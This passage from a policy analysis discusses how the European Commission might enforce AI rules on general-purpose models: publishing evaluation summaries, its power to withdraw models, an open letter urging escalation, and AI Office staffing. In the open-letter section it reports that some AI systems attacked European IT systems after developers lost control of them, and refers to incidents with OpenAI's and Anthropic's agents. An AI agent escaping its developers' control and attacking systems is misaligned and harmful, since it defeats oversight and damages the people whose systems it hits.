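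Most of these arguments concern what a summary contains and when it appears. The Commission could wait until the provider had answered or the case was closed, then publish the model and version, the risks tested, the depth of access and the general conclusion, without revealing any test questions. A provider whose model did well would often welcome this. The Commission might be more reluctant, because regular summaries would show how few evaluations it had carried out.

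### Calls to go further

The Commission has mentioned its strongest powers but has not used them. On 11 September 2026, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as Cornelißen reports. He was answering a question about incidents involving OpenAI's agents and said it was "high time" that providers got their house in order.

By November, three organisations that work on AI policy, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, had sent an open letter to EU leaders. They asked the Commission to follow its requests for information with what Uuk summarises as the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to market removal and fines. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them. They argued that systemic risk had changed sharply during 2026 because the latest models had acquired dangerous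 capabilities for cyberattacks and some AI systems had attacked European IT systems after their developers lost control of them.

The letter is right that the Commission does not need to wait for perfect answers before it tests a released model with systemic risk. Its case is weaker for the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, where the question is whether the companies contained and watched their agents properly. The Commission would learn more about that from documents, logs and interviews than from testing the model. An evaluation would be more useful for finding out whether the models now on sale can carry out such attacks for a customer.

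Enforcement of the Digital Services Act suggests how long this could take. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of the law's duties taking effect for the largest platforms, and that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The first fine, €120 million against X, came in December 2025, two years after the case opened. Christoph thinks the early cases still changed platforms' behavior by showing that the Commission would act.

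The AI Office has fewer people than the team that enforced that law. According to Christoph, Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times as many as the safety unit has now. A contested evaluation would need people to run the tests, manage the experts, prepare the file and defend the result in court, so the Office could probably handle only one or two at a time.
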